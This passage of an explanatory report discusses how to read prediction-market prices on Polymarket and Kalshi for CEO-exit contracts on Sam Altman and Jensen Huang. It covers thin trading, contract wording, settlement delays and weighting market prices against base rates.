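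Thin trading is easier to check. In May 2026, Polymarket's price for Altman leaving before 2027 was 23 cents, but traders had exchanged only $11.89 in the previous 24 hours, according to Orrery's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?*. The gap between the buying and selling prices was 5 cents. Musk's trial, then under way, justified some increase over the base rate, but one person with a few hundred dollars could probably have moved the price. When a market trades this little, the base rate is a better starting point than the price.

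Prices on Kalshi's contract on Huang's exit also showed signs of noise in its first days. International Business Times and Grigera Naón both reported them on 9 November. The chance of an exit before 2028 was 43 per cent in the first report and 52 in the second, while the chance of an exit before 2029 fell from 58 to 54. A single piece of news is unlikely to make an exit before 2028 much more probable and an exit before 2029 less probable.

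It helps to check what a contract counts before using its price. Kalshi's 2025 contract *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO this year?* would have paid out if OpenAI's chief executive changed, "including an interim CEO". Under that rule, a repeat of November 2023 would have counted as an exit on the first day, even if Altman returned on the fifth. By contrast, the rules of a contract on Nvidia's next chief executive ignored interim leaders. Polymarket's contract on whether Altman would be announced as returning to OpenAI's board by 30 November 2023 traded at a tenth of a cent (Struct's *sam altman back on openai board by nov 30*), and he returned as chief executive without a board seat.

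Even a clearly worded contract can take time to settle. Polymarket settles disputed contracts through UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on what happened. The contract on Altman's return was still open hours after OpenAI announced the agreement, because nobody had submitted a result, according to CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023).

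Prices for distant deadlines need a larger discount, because traders earn little by correcting them. Kalshi's price implies a 48 per cent chance that Huang leaves before 2028. If the true chance were 44 per cent, a trader who knew this could buy the opposite side for 52 cents and expect to make 4 cents, a return of about 8 per cent over 13 months, before fees and lost interest. Few people would tie up much money for that, so an error of a few points can last for months.

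For Huang, the forecast from past cases was a 23 per cent chance of a second exit within 90 days and 37 per cent within a year. Market prices for roughly the same 90 days average about 29 per cent. Traders could react to his testimony and to Trump's wavering support, but a small board will decide in private, so it seems fair to weight the market average and the forecast from past cases equally, which gives 26 per cent. For the one-year forecast, the market price is around 46 per cent, with a deadline slightly more than a year away. That price gets only a third of the weight because the horizon is long and the figures conflict, and the result is about 40 per cent.
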